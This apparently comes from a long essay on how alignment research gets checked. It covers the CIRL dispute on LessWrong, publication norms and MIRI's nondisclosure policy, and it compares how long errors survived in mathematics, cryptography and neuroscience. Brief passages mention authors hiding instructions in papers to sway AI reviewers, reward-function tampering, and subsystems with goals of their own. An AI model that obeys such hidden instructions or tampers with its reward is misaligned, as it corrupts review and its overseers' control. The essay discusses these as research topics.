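Hadfield-Menell said that as a graduate student he had read through a "weird jargon-y literature" and worked carefully, but the community rejected the result "basically thoughtlessly". He guessed that at least four in five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong had a similar experience. His first example was an economist who posted a model of the form "if x, then y", to which many people replied that x was false. The economist apparently never worked on alignment again. Hadfield-Menell would not name him,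 so nobody could check the story, and Habryka suspected that it left something out.

Habryka counted more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about CIRL on LessWrong. He had spent over 50 hours on it, and said that more than five researchers had worked on it full-time for years. If anything, he thought the community had given it too much attention. Hadfield-Menell objected to the quality of that attention. He said that for ten years people had sought him out at his lab and at conferences to persuade him that CIRL did not solve alignment, although he had never claimed that it did. Habryka's count can't resolve this complaint, because the posts could all repeat the same misreading.

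Hadfield-Menell saw CIRL as a language for stating alignment problems. Habryka answered that the critics were responding to Russell, the better-known co-author, who had promoted it in talks and in a popular book as the framework in which to develop AI. The two men were largely discussing different texts. The strongest claim Hadfield-Menell could find in the off-switch paper was that suitable uncertainty about objectives "leads to safer designs", which is far from claiming a solution. Critics could fairly attack any broader claim Russell made, but they were wrong to attribute it to the paper or to Hadfield-Menell.

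The underlying disagreement was about which sources should count, and the shared notation of MDPs and game theory did not settle it. Hadfield-Menell wanted people to judge a mathematical framework by the paper that defines it. Habryka said he would use "all the context I have available", including books, talks and tweets. The paper is enough for checking a derivation, but someone deciding whether to spend a career on CIRL also needs to know what its inventors think it is for.

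Lawrence Chan, who did his doctorate in Russell's group, partly agreed with both. He agreed with Hadfield-Menell that "framework" was the straightforward reading, guessed that the typical commenter on LessWrong had not read the paper, and thought MIRI deserved part of the blame for its relatively uncharitable treatment of CIRL. He agreed with Habryka that Russell had spoken about CIRL more often and in a different way, and that Hadfield-Menell had never explained his view on LessWrong. Chan had heard the explanation in person in about 2017 and regretted not writing it up. He thought someone could have substantially improved the conversation with about 25 hours of work, by using CIRL to analyse a proposal that LessWrong's readers already cared about.

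Chan also reported that academic referees often made the same mistake. One paper from the group compared two frameworks, but its reviewers treated it as an algorithm proposal and criticized it harshly. Even some of the group's own papers used CIRL more as an algorithm than as a framework. Hadfield-Menell, by contrast, found that academics understood the idea easily, though many paid little attention to a paper that cited Bostrom. If Chan is right, the confusion cannot be due only to LessWrong's private vocabulary, because the referees knew the established one.

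The exchange changed Habryka's mind a little. After talking to another former member of Russell's group, he saw something in the off-switch paper that he had missed. He then wrote a long summary accepting that Hadfield-Menell's intended use of CIRL had received little engagement, and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake. But the summary opened by disputing Hadfield-Menell's account of academic norms, which Hadfield-Menell had not wanted to debate. Hadfield-Menell declined to read the rest, and Habryka called him rude. Hadfield-Menell therefore missed the most useful concession in five days of argument, for a reason unrelated to notation.

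### Papers, posts and the cost of being read

In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described on LessWrong his attempts to persuade researchers outside universities to publish in machine-learning venues. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Krueger answered that a paper could reach strangers with valuable expertise, and suggested that funders make funding conditional on legible work. He also offered a cynical thought, which he said was not an accusation, that unpublished work is protected because newcomers have to approach the researcher and nobody more skilled comes along to demolish it.

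His claim about a moat was the weakest part of his case. As one reader replied, anyone can follow a link to a forum post, while many journals charge for access. But a machine-learning researcher with an academic background said he found research on LessWrong even harder to understand than academic papers, and that colleagues had told him the same.

The main objection to publishing in conferences and journals was the time it takes. One alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience thought that preparing conference papers would cut the real research he did on some projects by half or more. He reached neuroscientists in other ways, and believed that more of them knew his ideas than if he had put the same effort into journal articles. He had also written to researchers about their journal articles and learned that he might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to read them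 closely.

A defender of Krueger replied that researchers were weighing the wrong considerations, because most of the value of publication goes to other people. Suppose rewriting a post takes its author 100 hours and saves each of 50 outside readers 4 hours. The readers save 200 hours in total, but an author who counts only their own time will not do the rewriting. This is a good reason for funders to pay for it, but most posts may not have 50 such readers, and a conference paper may not be the most efficient way to reach them.

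Another researcher, who had recently moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, thought comments were better than peer review because experts discuss a journal article privately over months, while comments appear within days and everyone can learn from them. The debate over Thornley's post on coherence theorems supports this, because readers can follow each objection and his answer to it. But commenters choose what to read, whereas an editor can send a dull or unfamiliar argument to a competent reader who would not otherwise have read it. Wolfgang Schwarz examined functional decision theory because a journal had asked him to referee the paper, and the reviewer who found the gap in Lemma 7 had also been asked to review.

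That advantage disappears if the referee doesn't really read the paper. Transformer reported in 2025 that reviewing in computer science is obligatory, difficult and unpaid, and that overworked academics increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, condemned the practice and also forbade authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from an AI. Review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

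Several people in Krueger's discussion favoured the compromise of posting preprints on arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers share papers before review. Preprints do not have to pass referees, but they still take work. arXiv's moderators had rejected some hastily converted forum posts. One researcher who had turned forum material into two preprints had to rewrite and expand both substantially, but thought the effort clearly worthwhile.

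### Research that outsiders never see

MIRI went furthest in keeping its research private. In November 2018 Soares announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone deliberately decided to release them. He argued that a better understanding of intelligence might help others build dangerous systems sooner. He also said that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to worry about whether each idea was safe to share, and that explaining unfinished work to outsiders distracted them from doing it.

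None of these reasons depends on a wish to avoid criticism, and the first could justify keeping some results secret no matter how useful outside checking is. But the policy removed the first of Longino's conditions for the work it covered, and clear definitions in that work could not help critics who never saw them. MIRI continued to publish some theory, including the paper version of *Embedded Agency* in 2019.

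In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017, which were the main subject of the policy, and said it was considering a change of strategy. So insiders can recognise that a programme is not working, but nobody outside can tell whether a reader with different training would have recognised it earlier or found a way to make it work.

Private circulation is common on a smaller scale. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, covers papers and blog posts but leaves out "gdoc samizdat", its term for drafts passed around as shared documents. Companies also have commercial reasons to be selective. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. Another former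 employee, a researcher, said in the same article that claims about AI's benefits faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its dangers. If that is accurate, outsiders see a biased sample of the company's results, and checking the published ones more carefully cannot correct the bias.

### What people have measured

The evidence so far consists mostly of individual experiences. A few researchers have tried to study the community more systematically.

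Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in "Mind the Gap!" (2025), analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They compared research on AI safety, which they associate with scheming and existential risk, with research on AI ethics, which concerns present harms such as bias. Over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community or the other. If the two groups were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be 50 per cent. If one group contained 70 per cent of the researchers, it would be 58 per cent:

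0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

So the groups are separate, though people in any two specialities mostly work with their own colleagues. About 5 per cent of the papers, some 320, accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the groups, so losing a few well-connected researchers would cut much of the contact.

Co-authorship is an imperfect measure of criticism, because people can read and refute work by strangers. The sample is also limited to conference papers, so it leaves out LessWrong and most of agent foundations. Work that appears only on forums is probably more isolated than the work Roytburg and Miller counted.

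Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how such a community sustains itself in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (*First Monday*, 2024). They examined its online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and they argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other. A newcomer may learn about the risks on a forum, get career advice from people who share its assumptions, and then compete for a prize that those people judge. An assumption could plausibly go unchallenged this way, but their study is qualitative, so it cannot show how often that happens. University departments also train, hire and reward people who share their assumptions.

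Vael Gates and Collin Burns came closest to testing the effect of the writing itself. In 2022 they showed introductory texts on AI safety to 28 researchers chosen at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers said how much they liked and agreed with each text, and how informative they found it. They preferred technical texts written by machine-learning researchers for others in their field. Jacob Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI" did best, and Joe Carlsmith's more philosophical essay on power-seeking AI did worst.

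This result supports the common advice to write for the reader's field, but it doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because the texts also differed in argument, length and author. With 28 people, a result of 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Gates and Burns measured whether readers found a text compelling, whereas a safety claim needs readers who can find its mistakes. Readers might accept an error more easily when the text is fluent and uses familiar terms.

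### Recruiting people to check

Alignment researchers now have at least one peer-reviewed venue for their subject. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a special track on alignment at its 2025 conference, with Hadfield-Menell among the chairs. Referees had to judge, among other things, whether the evaluation of a method was sufficient to prove that it helped to achieve or understand alignment, so they were supposed to consider how a result applied to real systems as well as how it was derived. AAAI published the accepted papers as a separate issue of its proceedings.

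AAAI's special track on AI alignment returned the following year. Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces an invitation that presents the subject as research questions, such as how to model a diverse set of human preferences accurately. A statistician or an economist could understand that without having read anything on LessWrong. According to the *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*, full papers were due on 1 August 2025 and final decisions on 8 November, 99 days later. The organisers announced a first round of rejections on 12 September, and only the remaining authors could answer the referees, during one week in October. By contrast, a debate in a forum's comments can go on for as long as anyone is interested.

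Referees on such a track examine submissions, which are new work. dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), a bibliography of that year's conference, lists in the alignment track a risk-aware technique for language models and a method for explaining an AI system's decisions. A conference can catch errors in papers like these before publication, but it has no procedure for asking a probabilist to check a ten-year-old theorem posted on a forum.

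UK AISI's Alignment Project has a similar limitation, because it selects and funds new research. But some of the newcomers it attracts may find faults in the literature once they know it, as Thornley did during a fellowship.

Smaller changes might make forum posts easier for academics to use. In a discussion on *Oliver Daniels Koch's Shortform*, one person proposed that LessWrong assign DOIs, the permanent identifiers journals give to articles, to posts whose authors request them. A DOI makes work easier to cite, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to read it. Another person mentioned a blogging platform, built by neuroscientists, that gives every post a DOI. Nearly all its posts came from the people who ran it and their close friends, though the platform was still very new.

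### Vocabulary, manners, money and prestige

One participant in Krueger's discussion had shown LessWrong articles to people who worked in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed that journals had reasons to reject the work. Others found it too loosely connected to code and mathematics to tell whether it was wrong. Familiar notation might have let the second group check the argument, but it would not have changed the first group's response unless the work also carried the name of a known author or journal.

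Familiar mathematics and polite readers don't guarantee that a paper will be discussed either. During the CIRL exchange, another academic said that he had designed an agent with a proof that it would consider human extinction maximally bad. He said the work had met with a lack of interest on LessWrong, though no rudeness. Habryka blamed the density of the paper, while the academic suspected that people were reluctant to accept a result that made catastrophe look less likely. Both explanations fit what happened. To choose between them, we would need to know how the forum treats equally dense papers with alarming conclusions, which Habryka said also get little discussion.

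The effect of a comment's tone on researchers is hard to predict from its wording alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky once began a comment on another researcher's post by announcing "the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Habryka disliked the tone but thought the comment addressed the argument. The researcher kept posting on LessWrong, but Hadfield-Menell gave such replies as a reason he had never started posting there. An established academic loses little by taking his work elsewhere, so a hostile forum may drive away the people whose criticism it most needs.

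Fear of losing funding can discourage criticism even when everyone would understand it. Two academics who wrote a critique of research on existential risk reported that it had lost them friends, collaborators and mentors. One point in dispute was whether funders might stop supporting them and their institutions. The concentration of funding makes this a reasonable fear. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer. Yet the same funder paid for the 2016 review of MIRI and is the main funder of Transformer, which published this criticism of the field. A dominant funder can largely choose whether to silence critics or employ them.

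People get a hearing more easily from those who already know them. Alex Altair told Transformer that when he vetted applicants for Dovetail, the group with which Gillen and Harwood did their work on natural latents, it was much easier to deal with people he already knew. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from its members, and professional work on alignment is not enough by itself. These are sensible ways to save time and keep out bad material, but a stranger who has found an error has to get past them, and even a clear proof doesn't help until someone agrees to look at it.

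An experiment could separate these effects better than any of the cases. Researchers could take several alignment arguments with known errors and write each in two versions, one in forum vocabulary and one in standard mathematics. They could then assign the versions at random to paid experts, show the author's name to only half of them, and count how many find the error. Payment would remove most of the difference in motivation, so any remaining gap would measure how much the vocabulary hinders a willing reader. To measure how many readers it deters from starting, researchers would have to offer people a choice of the same texts without pay and record which ones they open.

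## How long errors lasted in mathematics, cryptography and neuroscience

Alignment research is too young to show how long errors last in private and shared vocabularies, but older fields have longer records. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture and Karl Friston's free energy principle each came with a private framework that few other people had mastered. The security proof for OAEP, an encryption scheme, and a theorem by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky used definitions that their fields already shared. Critics eventually published objections to all four.

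### The abc conjecture

The conjecture is about whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. Take every prime that divides a, b or c, count each once, and multiply them to get R. Quanta Magazine (2018) gives two examples. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so R is 210, much larger than 21. For 5 + 27 = 32, they are 2, 3 and 5, so R is 30, which is smaller than 32. Cases like this are very rare. The conjecture is that for any exponent k above 1, only finitely many triples satisfy

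c > R^k

If k is 1.1, for example, 30^1.1 is about 42, so 5 + 27 = 32 is no longer an exception.

Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, announced a proof of about 1,000 pages in 2012. It rested on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed alone over some 20 years. According to Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern*, pages of cryptic definitions led to brief "proofs" that the result followed from the definitions. Mochizuki refused to travel abroad to explain the theory, so other number theorists had to learn it mostly from the text before they could tell whether the proof worked.

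In 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited Mochizuki to discuss the proof, then published an objection to Corollary 3.12, an inequality that the rest of the proof depends on. The argument for it compares sizes measured on several copies of the real number line. Scholze and Stix argued that if you match up the copies consistently, the scaling factors drop out and the inequality gives no information. Mochizuki replied that they had treated different objects as the same. Testing numbers can't settle the dispute, because the conjecture may be true even if the proof fails.

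A journal run by Mochizuki's institute published a revised version in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, though other editors handled the paper. Most specialists still consider the conjecture open, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, and hardly any will comment on the dispute. Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, finds a gap in Mochizuki's work and believes that his own theory fills it. In *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture* (2025), he presents the conjecture as proved by his papers and Mochizuki's together. Neither Scholze nor Mochizuki has accepted this.

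A proof in Lean might persuade both sides. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) still treated the objections as misunderstandings, but he included a section on Lean. Six months later, in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he reported "first steps" and skeletal code for the step to Corollary 3.12. Separately, the ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan has started a project to build a Lean library for the surrounding field and to check IUT.

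By comparison, Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Number theorists had agreed for decades on what its definitions meant. The disagreement over IUT is about which objects count as the same, so it could continue as a disagreement about the Lean definitions. An outline cannot settle the disagreement if it still omits the disputed part.

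### The free energy principle

Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, presented the free energy principle as a theory of the brain in 2006 and later extended it to living things in general. The idea is roughly that anything which keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses. It does this by minimising a quantity called free energy:

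F = −ln P(sensation) + KL(guess, correct inference)

The first term measures how surprising the sensation is. The second is the KL divergence, the measure of error also used in the work on natural latents. Suppose you hear a sound that had a probability of one half, and the correct inference from it is an 80 per cent chance of rain. If you guess 50 per cent, the free energy is about 0.92. Changing your guess to 80 per cent lowers it to 0.69, which is the surprise alone.

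Statisticians already used this formula. The argument that physical systems minimise free energy was harder to check, because its terms changed from paper to paper. One of them is the *Markov blanket*, Pearl's name for a set of variables that, once known, make one part of a system statistically independent of the rest. Suppose two rooms exchange heat only with the wall between them, which contains a pipe that carries hot or cold water at random. Neither room affects the other directly, so in one sense the wall is a blanket. But if the wall was hot an hour ago and has just cooled, both rooms may still be warm. Even if you know the wall's present temperature, finding one room warm is evidence that the other is warm too, so the wall is not a blanket in the statistical sense.

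Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that several published definitions of the Markov blanket were not equivalent. They also found that important steps needed unstated assumptions, and they gave counterexamples to the original version of a central lemma. Newer papers had changed which variables represented the system's guess, so a refutation of one version might not apply to the next. The critics said their results did not rule out the general idea.

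The critique appeared as a preprint in January 2020, six to seven years after its main target, Friston's 2013 paper "Life as we know it". Friston and his colleague Thomas Parr had commented on an earlier version. The journal *Entropy* published the critique in March 2021, and Friston, Parr and Lancelot Da Costa replied there in August. They described the 2013 paper as an early formulation and used the criticisms to restate the argument, distinguishing more clearly between exact and approximate inference.

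In May 2021 Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the principle on the simplest systems it was supposed to cover. They found that its conditions held for only a narrow range of these systems and that one step confused the average of a system's changes with the change in its average state. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, who defend the principle, accepted in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022) that the equations were ambiguous but disputed another part of the critique. They also said that discussion of the critique had greatly improved people's understanding of the formalism. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) cites three published comments on this second critique, so the principle's supporters were clearly not ignoring it. Neither exchange settled how much the principle explains about brains.

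### OAEP and the altered message

RSA is a widely used encryption method in which anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt. In its raw form, RSA lets people alter messages they can't read. For example, a toy version encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 4 becomes 31 and 2 becomes 8. Multiplying 31 by 8 and taking the remainder again gives 17, which is the encryption of 8. Someone who intercepts an encrypted bid of 4 can therefore double it.

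Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced OAEP in 1994 to prevent this. It mixes the message m with a random string r before encryption:

s = m ⊕ G(r)

t = r ⊕ H(s)

The symbol ⊕ combines two strings of bits into one that has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. G and H are public scrambling functions, which the proof treats as if their outputs were random. The sender then encrypts s and t together.

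Bellare and Rogaway's proof was supposed to cover an attacker who can have any encrypted message decrypted except the one she wants to read. They argued that nobody could produce a valid encrypted message without already knowing its contents, so the decryptions would teach her nothing. They overlooked an attacker who produces a new encrypted message by altering the one she wants to read.

Shoup (2000), in *OAEP Reconsidered*, pointed out this gap and proved that no standard proof could close it for every encryption function. Suppose a function leaves s readable and hides only t, but lets anyone flip chosen bits of t without seeing them. The attacker can then read the message in four steps:

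1. She flips one bit of the message inside s, which gives s′.
2. She compares H(s) with H(s′) and flips the bits of t where they differ, so that r stays the same.
3. She asks for the decryption of this new message and gets m with one bit changed.
4. She flips the bit back.

RSA does not leave s readable, so this attack fails against it. In *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2000) proved that OAEP is secure if nobody can recover s, and that with RSA, recovering s is as hard as recovering the whole input. The repair arrived on 27 November 2000, the same month as the objection, and the two preprints have consecutive numbers in the cryptographers' archive. Both papers appeared at a leading conference in 2001.

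The repaired proof gives a weaker guarantee. It turns an attack on OAEP into a method for breaking RSA, but the method's chance of success is roughly the square of the attack's. An attack that succeeds once in a million tries yields a method that succeeds less than once in a trillion, and ruling out such a method requires very strong confidence in RSA. Boldyreva (2009), in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP*, therefore described the guaranteed security as not very high at practical key sizes. RSA-OAEP nevertheless remained standard, and its users had not needed to replace it.

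### The theorem that Voevodsky believed until 2013

Topologists study the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending. Alexander Grothendieck suggested using algebra to record these properties by listing the shape's points, the paths between them, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations of those deformations, and so on. In 1990 Kapranov and Voevodsky announced that this could be done with an especially simple kind of algebra, in which the rules for combining paths and deformations hold exactly. They published the full paper in 1991.

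In October 1998 Carlos Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, showed that this algebra cannot describe the surface of an ordinary sphere. Two deformations can go side by side or one above the other, and one of the exact rules makes the order of combining four of them irrelevant. Let e be a deformation that changes nothing. Then

(a beside e) above (e beside b) = (a above e) beside (e above b)

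Combining something with e leaves it as it was, so this reduces to "a above b = a beside b". Putting e in the other two places gives

(e beside a) above (b beside e) = (e above b) beside (a above e)

which reduces to "a above b = b beside a". So a beside b is exactly the same as b beside a. In an actual shape, you can swap a and b only by sliding them around each other, and on a sphere this leaves a twist that matters. The exact rules erase the twist.

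Simpson called the phenomenon "well-known", but earlier results covered only particular methods of turning the algebra into shapes, and Kapranov and Voevodsky used their own. They had considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Simpson's new argument covered every reasonable method.

Simpson could not find the mistake in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof. Voevodsky recalled in his slides *Univalent Foundations* (2014) that this left it unclear whether the error was in their paper or in Simpson's counterexample. He also blamed mathematicians' system of trust. He and Kapranov had strong reputations, and although others stopped using the theorem, nobody challenged them. Voevodsky was sure they were right until autumn 2013. He then told Nautilus, in *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren’t What They Used to Be*, that they had proved the claim in all the difficult cases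 but it was false in the simple one, which they "never bothered to check".

Finding the faulty step took even longer. Simon Henry wrote in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) that most people seemed to accept Simpson's result but that, as far as he knew, it was still unclear where the mistake was. In *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020), Hadzihasanovic traced it to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4 and gave a counterexample to that sentence. Other mathematicians had already suspected the lemma. According to Hadzihasanovic, Simpson could not locate the mistake because the original paper gave few details and the combinatorics were notoriously intricate. Although the definitions were standard, the proof was too compressed to check line by line.

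### Delays and settlements

| Claim | Published | Objection | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the abc conjecture | 2012 | Scholze and Stix, 2018 | 6 years | Still in dispute |
| Free energy principle (2013 version) | 2013 | Biehl and colleagues, January 2020 | 6 to 7 years | Reply in 2021 and a restated argument |
| Security proof for OAEP | 1994 | Shoup, November 2000 | 6 years | Repair for RSA the same month |
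| Kapranov–Voevodsky theorem | 1990 | Simpson, October 1998 | 8 years | Voevodsky agreed in 2013; faulty step located by 2020 |

Errors took nearly as long to find in shared frameworks as in private ones, and the longest delay was in a shared framework. If we count the free energy principle from 2006 instead, its delay doubles to about 14 years, and errors in private frameworks seem to take longer to find. The comparison depends on which version of a changing theory critics should have found the error in.

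Delays also vary within a single field. Voevodsky's slides describe a paper he wrote in 1992–93 that several groups studied in seminars and used in their own work, but none of them noticed that a key lemma was false. He found the mistake himself in 1999 or 2000, while Pierre Deligne was checking every step of his lectures. Andrei Suslin found an error in a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch, in the same area, soon after it came out. Voevodsky concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it resembles arguments that people know to be correct.

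The disputes went very differently once someone objected. Shoup identified the faulty inference and described an attacker who exploited it, so other cryptographers could see which extra assumption would rule out such an attacker. Simpson refuted the theorem but could not find the faulty step in its proof, so Voevodsky could still doubt the refutation. Scholze and Stix objected to a particular step, but they had to simplify Mochizuki's objects to explain why, and he denies that the simplified objects are his. Biehl and colleagues could give counterexamples because the free energy principle's claims, despite their private vocabulary, are in ordinary probability theory.

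Shared definitions helped third parties decide for themselves. Any topologist could work through Simpson's argument, so the Kapranov–Voevodsky theorem fell out of use long before Voevodsky gave it up, and his fifteen years of disagreement did little damage. In 2025, *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* described the refutation as conclusive. In the abc dispute, a mathematician who wants to form an independent opinion has to learn IUT first. Most have probably relied on the reputations of the people involved, which is also how the Kapranov–Voevodsky theorem survived its first eight years.

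### Four cases are not a sample

These cases are famous partly because someone found a fault, so they are no evidence about errors that nobody has noticed. A field that never caught its mistakes would have no long delays to report. *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* notes that little is known, beyond anecdotes, about how often published proofs are wrong. Without that figure, a long list of corrections could mean either that authors make many mistakes or that readers catch a large share of them.

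A different choice of cases could also reverse the impression that shared frameworks make disputes easier to settle. In 1996 Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono posted an important paper in symplectic geometry, an established field that grew out of the mathematics of motion. More than fifteen years later, Dusa McDuff and Katrin Wehrheim publicly questioned its accuracy. Quanta Magazine (2017) reported tension between the two sides over how serious the errors were and who deserved credit for fixing them. If this case replaced OAEP, neither of the disputes within a shared framework would have been settled quickly.

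The four cases differ in much more than vocabulary. OAEP protected real messages, so cryptographers had a practical reason to examine it, while few people needed the Kapranov–Voevodsky theorem. Mochizuki's unwillingness to travel might have slowed the checking of an ordinary proof too. If his proof of the abc conjecture turns out to be correct, that case has no error whose duration could be measured.

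Even if the two shortest delays had belonged to the two shared frameworks, that would have been weak evidence that vocabulary matters. There are six ways to pick two cases out of four, so this result would occur one time in six if vocabulary made no difference.

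## What established formalisms can hide

The Kapranov–Voevodsky theorem stood for eight years even though its readers knew all the definitions and could have found the mistake by checking the proof closely enough. Critics of borrowed mathematics worry more about mistakes in the definitions, which trained readers have learned to accept. They also argue that a standard formalism can lead researchers to neglect subjects and ideas that don't fit it, and that researchers sometimes do better work when they communicate less.

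### Errors that every reader has learned to accept

Suppose ten outsiders read a flawed claim, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing the flaw. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. But if half of all flaws lie in assumptions that the readers were trained not to question, the chance falls to about 49 per cent, and adding a thousand readers with the same training can't raise it above 50 per cent.

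Tan Zhi Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, thinks alignment research contains flaws of this kind. In an online discussion, Xuan wrote that they are often "implicit in the mathematical foundations of decision theory" and tend to go unnoticed. For example, someone who defines rationality as maximising expected future reward has taken a position on what rationality and value are. They will not discover other plausible positions by checking what follows from the definition.

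One commenter objected that a reward function can express almost any view if it depends on the whole history of events. Suppose a robot has promised to meet Alice at the station at noon. A reward based only on the robot's location can't distinguish keeping the promise from passing through the station by chance, but adding a record of the promise to the state solves this. Xuan agreed but still had two worries. The first was that describing all motivation as reward hides the fact that many goals are steps in a larger plan, which people can give reasons for. The second was that a system may fail to learn what its reward function can express. Xuan doubted that a neural network trained by reward would learn the concept of a promise well enough to apply it in new situations, unless its designers built in a bias towards suitable logical structures.

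Xuan and three co-authors developed the criticism in "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024). They argue that preferences do not adequately represent human values, partly because some values cannot be ranked on one scale, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. They think developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

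The best reply is that these critics knew the standard tools. Xuan was working on computer models that infer people's goals from their behaviour, and the 2024 paper relies on arguments that decision theorists had already made against their own theory. Training in a formalism evidently doesn't stop everyone from questioning it. The problem is likely to be worse with a custom framework, because nearly everyone who understands it learned it from its inventors. The remedy for shared blind spots is to recruit readers from several fields, and Xuan wanted alignment researchers to pay more attention to cognitive science.

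Experts may also see a weakness but have reasons not to address it. Xuan recalls a debate at the 2019 AAAI conference in which most of the audience voted against the proposition that AI researchers should keep focusing mostly on machine learning, even though most of the conference's papers were about machine learning. Someone suggested, to some laughter, that people wrote such papers because those were the ones they could get published.

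### The agent outside its world

Demski and Garrabrant's complaint in "Embedded Agency", that existing theory describes an agent separate from its world, is about a particular feature of the mathematics. In an MDP, the value V(s) of being in state s under the best policy satisfies this equation:

V(s) = R(s) + γ × max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

R(s) is the reward in state s, γ is the discount rate, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. To find the best action, the agent needs these probabilities for every action, including those it will never take. The separation between agent and environment guarantees that they exist, because the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent chose it. The policy is not part of any state, so nothing in the world can read, copy or damage it.

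A real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world. If the computer has n bits of memory, the memory alone can be in 2ⁿ configurations, so the world has at least 2ⁿ states. A table that lists one of two actions for every state needs at least 2ⁿ bits, which is always more than n. With 10 bits of memory, the table would need 1,024. An agent inside the world therefore has to work with a simplified model of it, whereas the theory of MDPs lets the agent consider every state without accounting for the memory or computation this takes.

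Demski and Garrabrant sort what the separation leaves out into four groups of problems:

- *Decision theory.* The agent has to compare its options when its own choice is a fact about the world, as in the example with the $5 and $10 bills.
- *Embedded world-models.* The agent has to reason about a world too large for any of its hypotheses to describe exactly.
- *Robust delegation.* The agent may build a more capable successor, or become one, and needs that successor to pursue the same goals.
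- *Subsystem alignment.* Parts of the agent may work against the whole, for example if it searches for useful programs and finds one with goals of its own.

The last two problems are close to the alignment problem, since people building advanced AI are also delegating to something that may become more capable than they are. An ordinary MDP cannot represent either problem because it has only one agent, with no successor and no parts.

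A modeller who knows what is missing can often add it. Everitt and his colleagues made the possibility of tampering with the reward function visible by giving that function its own node in a diagram. But some repairs still leave part of the problem outside the model. Someone might represent the resources used by thinking by adding the action "think for another second", yet the policy that decides whether to think would still run outside the modelled world and use no resources. MIRI complained in 2016 that the standard simplifications of online learning removed the problem it cared about. Holtman found that a single influence diagram could not distinguish his safer agent from an unprotected one.

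Separating an agent from its environment does little harm in a model of a warehouse robot that can't access its own software, but it makes a proof about a system that can rewrite its own code much less useful. A reader who knows MDPs well may not notice this problem, because every MDP makes the same separation.

### Looking for the concept first

John Wentworth thinks researchers should find the right definitions before they try to prove much. In "Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation" (2022), he argues that a measure which usually tracks what we want tends to stop tracking it when a powerful system optimises for the measure. He wants definitions that still hold under such optimisation, and calls such a definition the "True Name" of a thing.

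Correlation can miss a leak that mutual information detects. Suppose an engineer doesn't want a device's output Y to reveal a secret number X, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so she checks that X and Y are uncorrelated. If Y = X², their correlation is zero, but an output of 0 reveals that X is 0. Mutual information is zero only when Y reveals nothing about X, and here it is about 0.92 bits. A system told to minimise correlation could leave this leak in place, but reducing mutual information to zero would remove it.

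If we have no such definition of an agent or a human value, proving theorems about a nearby concept instead may be like certifying the device by its correlation. Outside experts could correctly confirm that every step is valid, but the secret would still leak.

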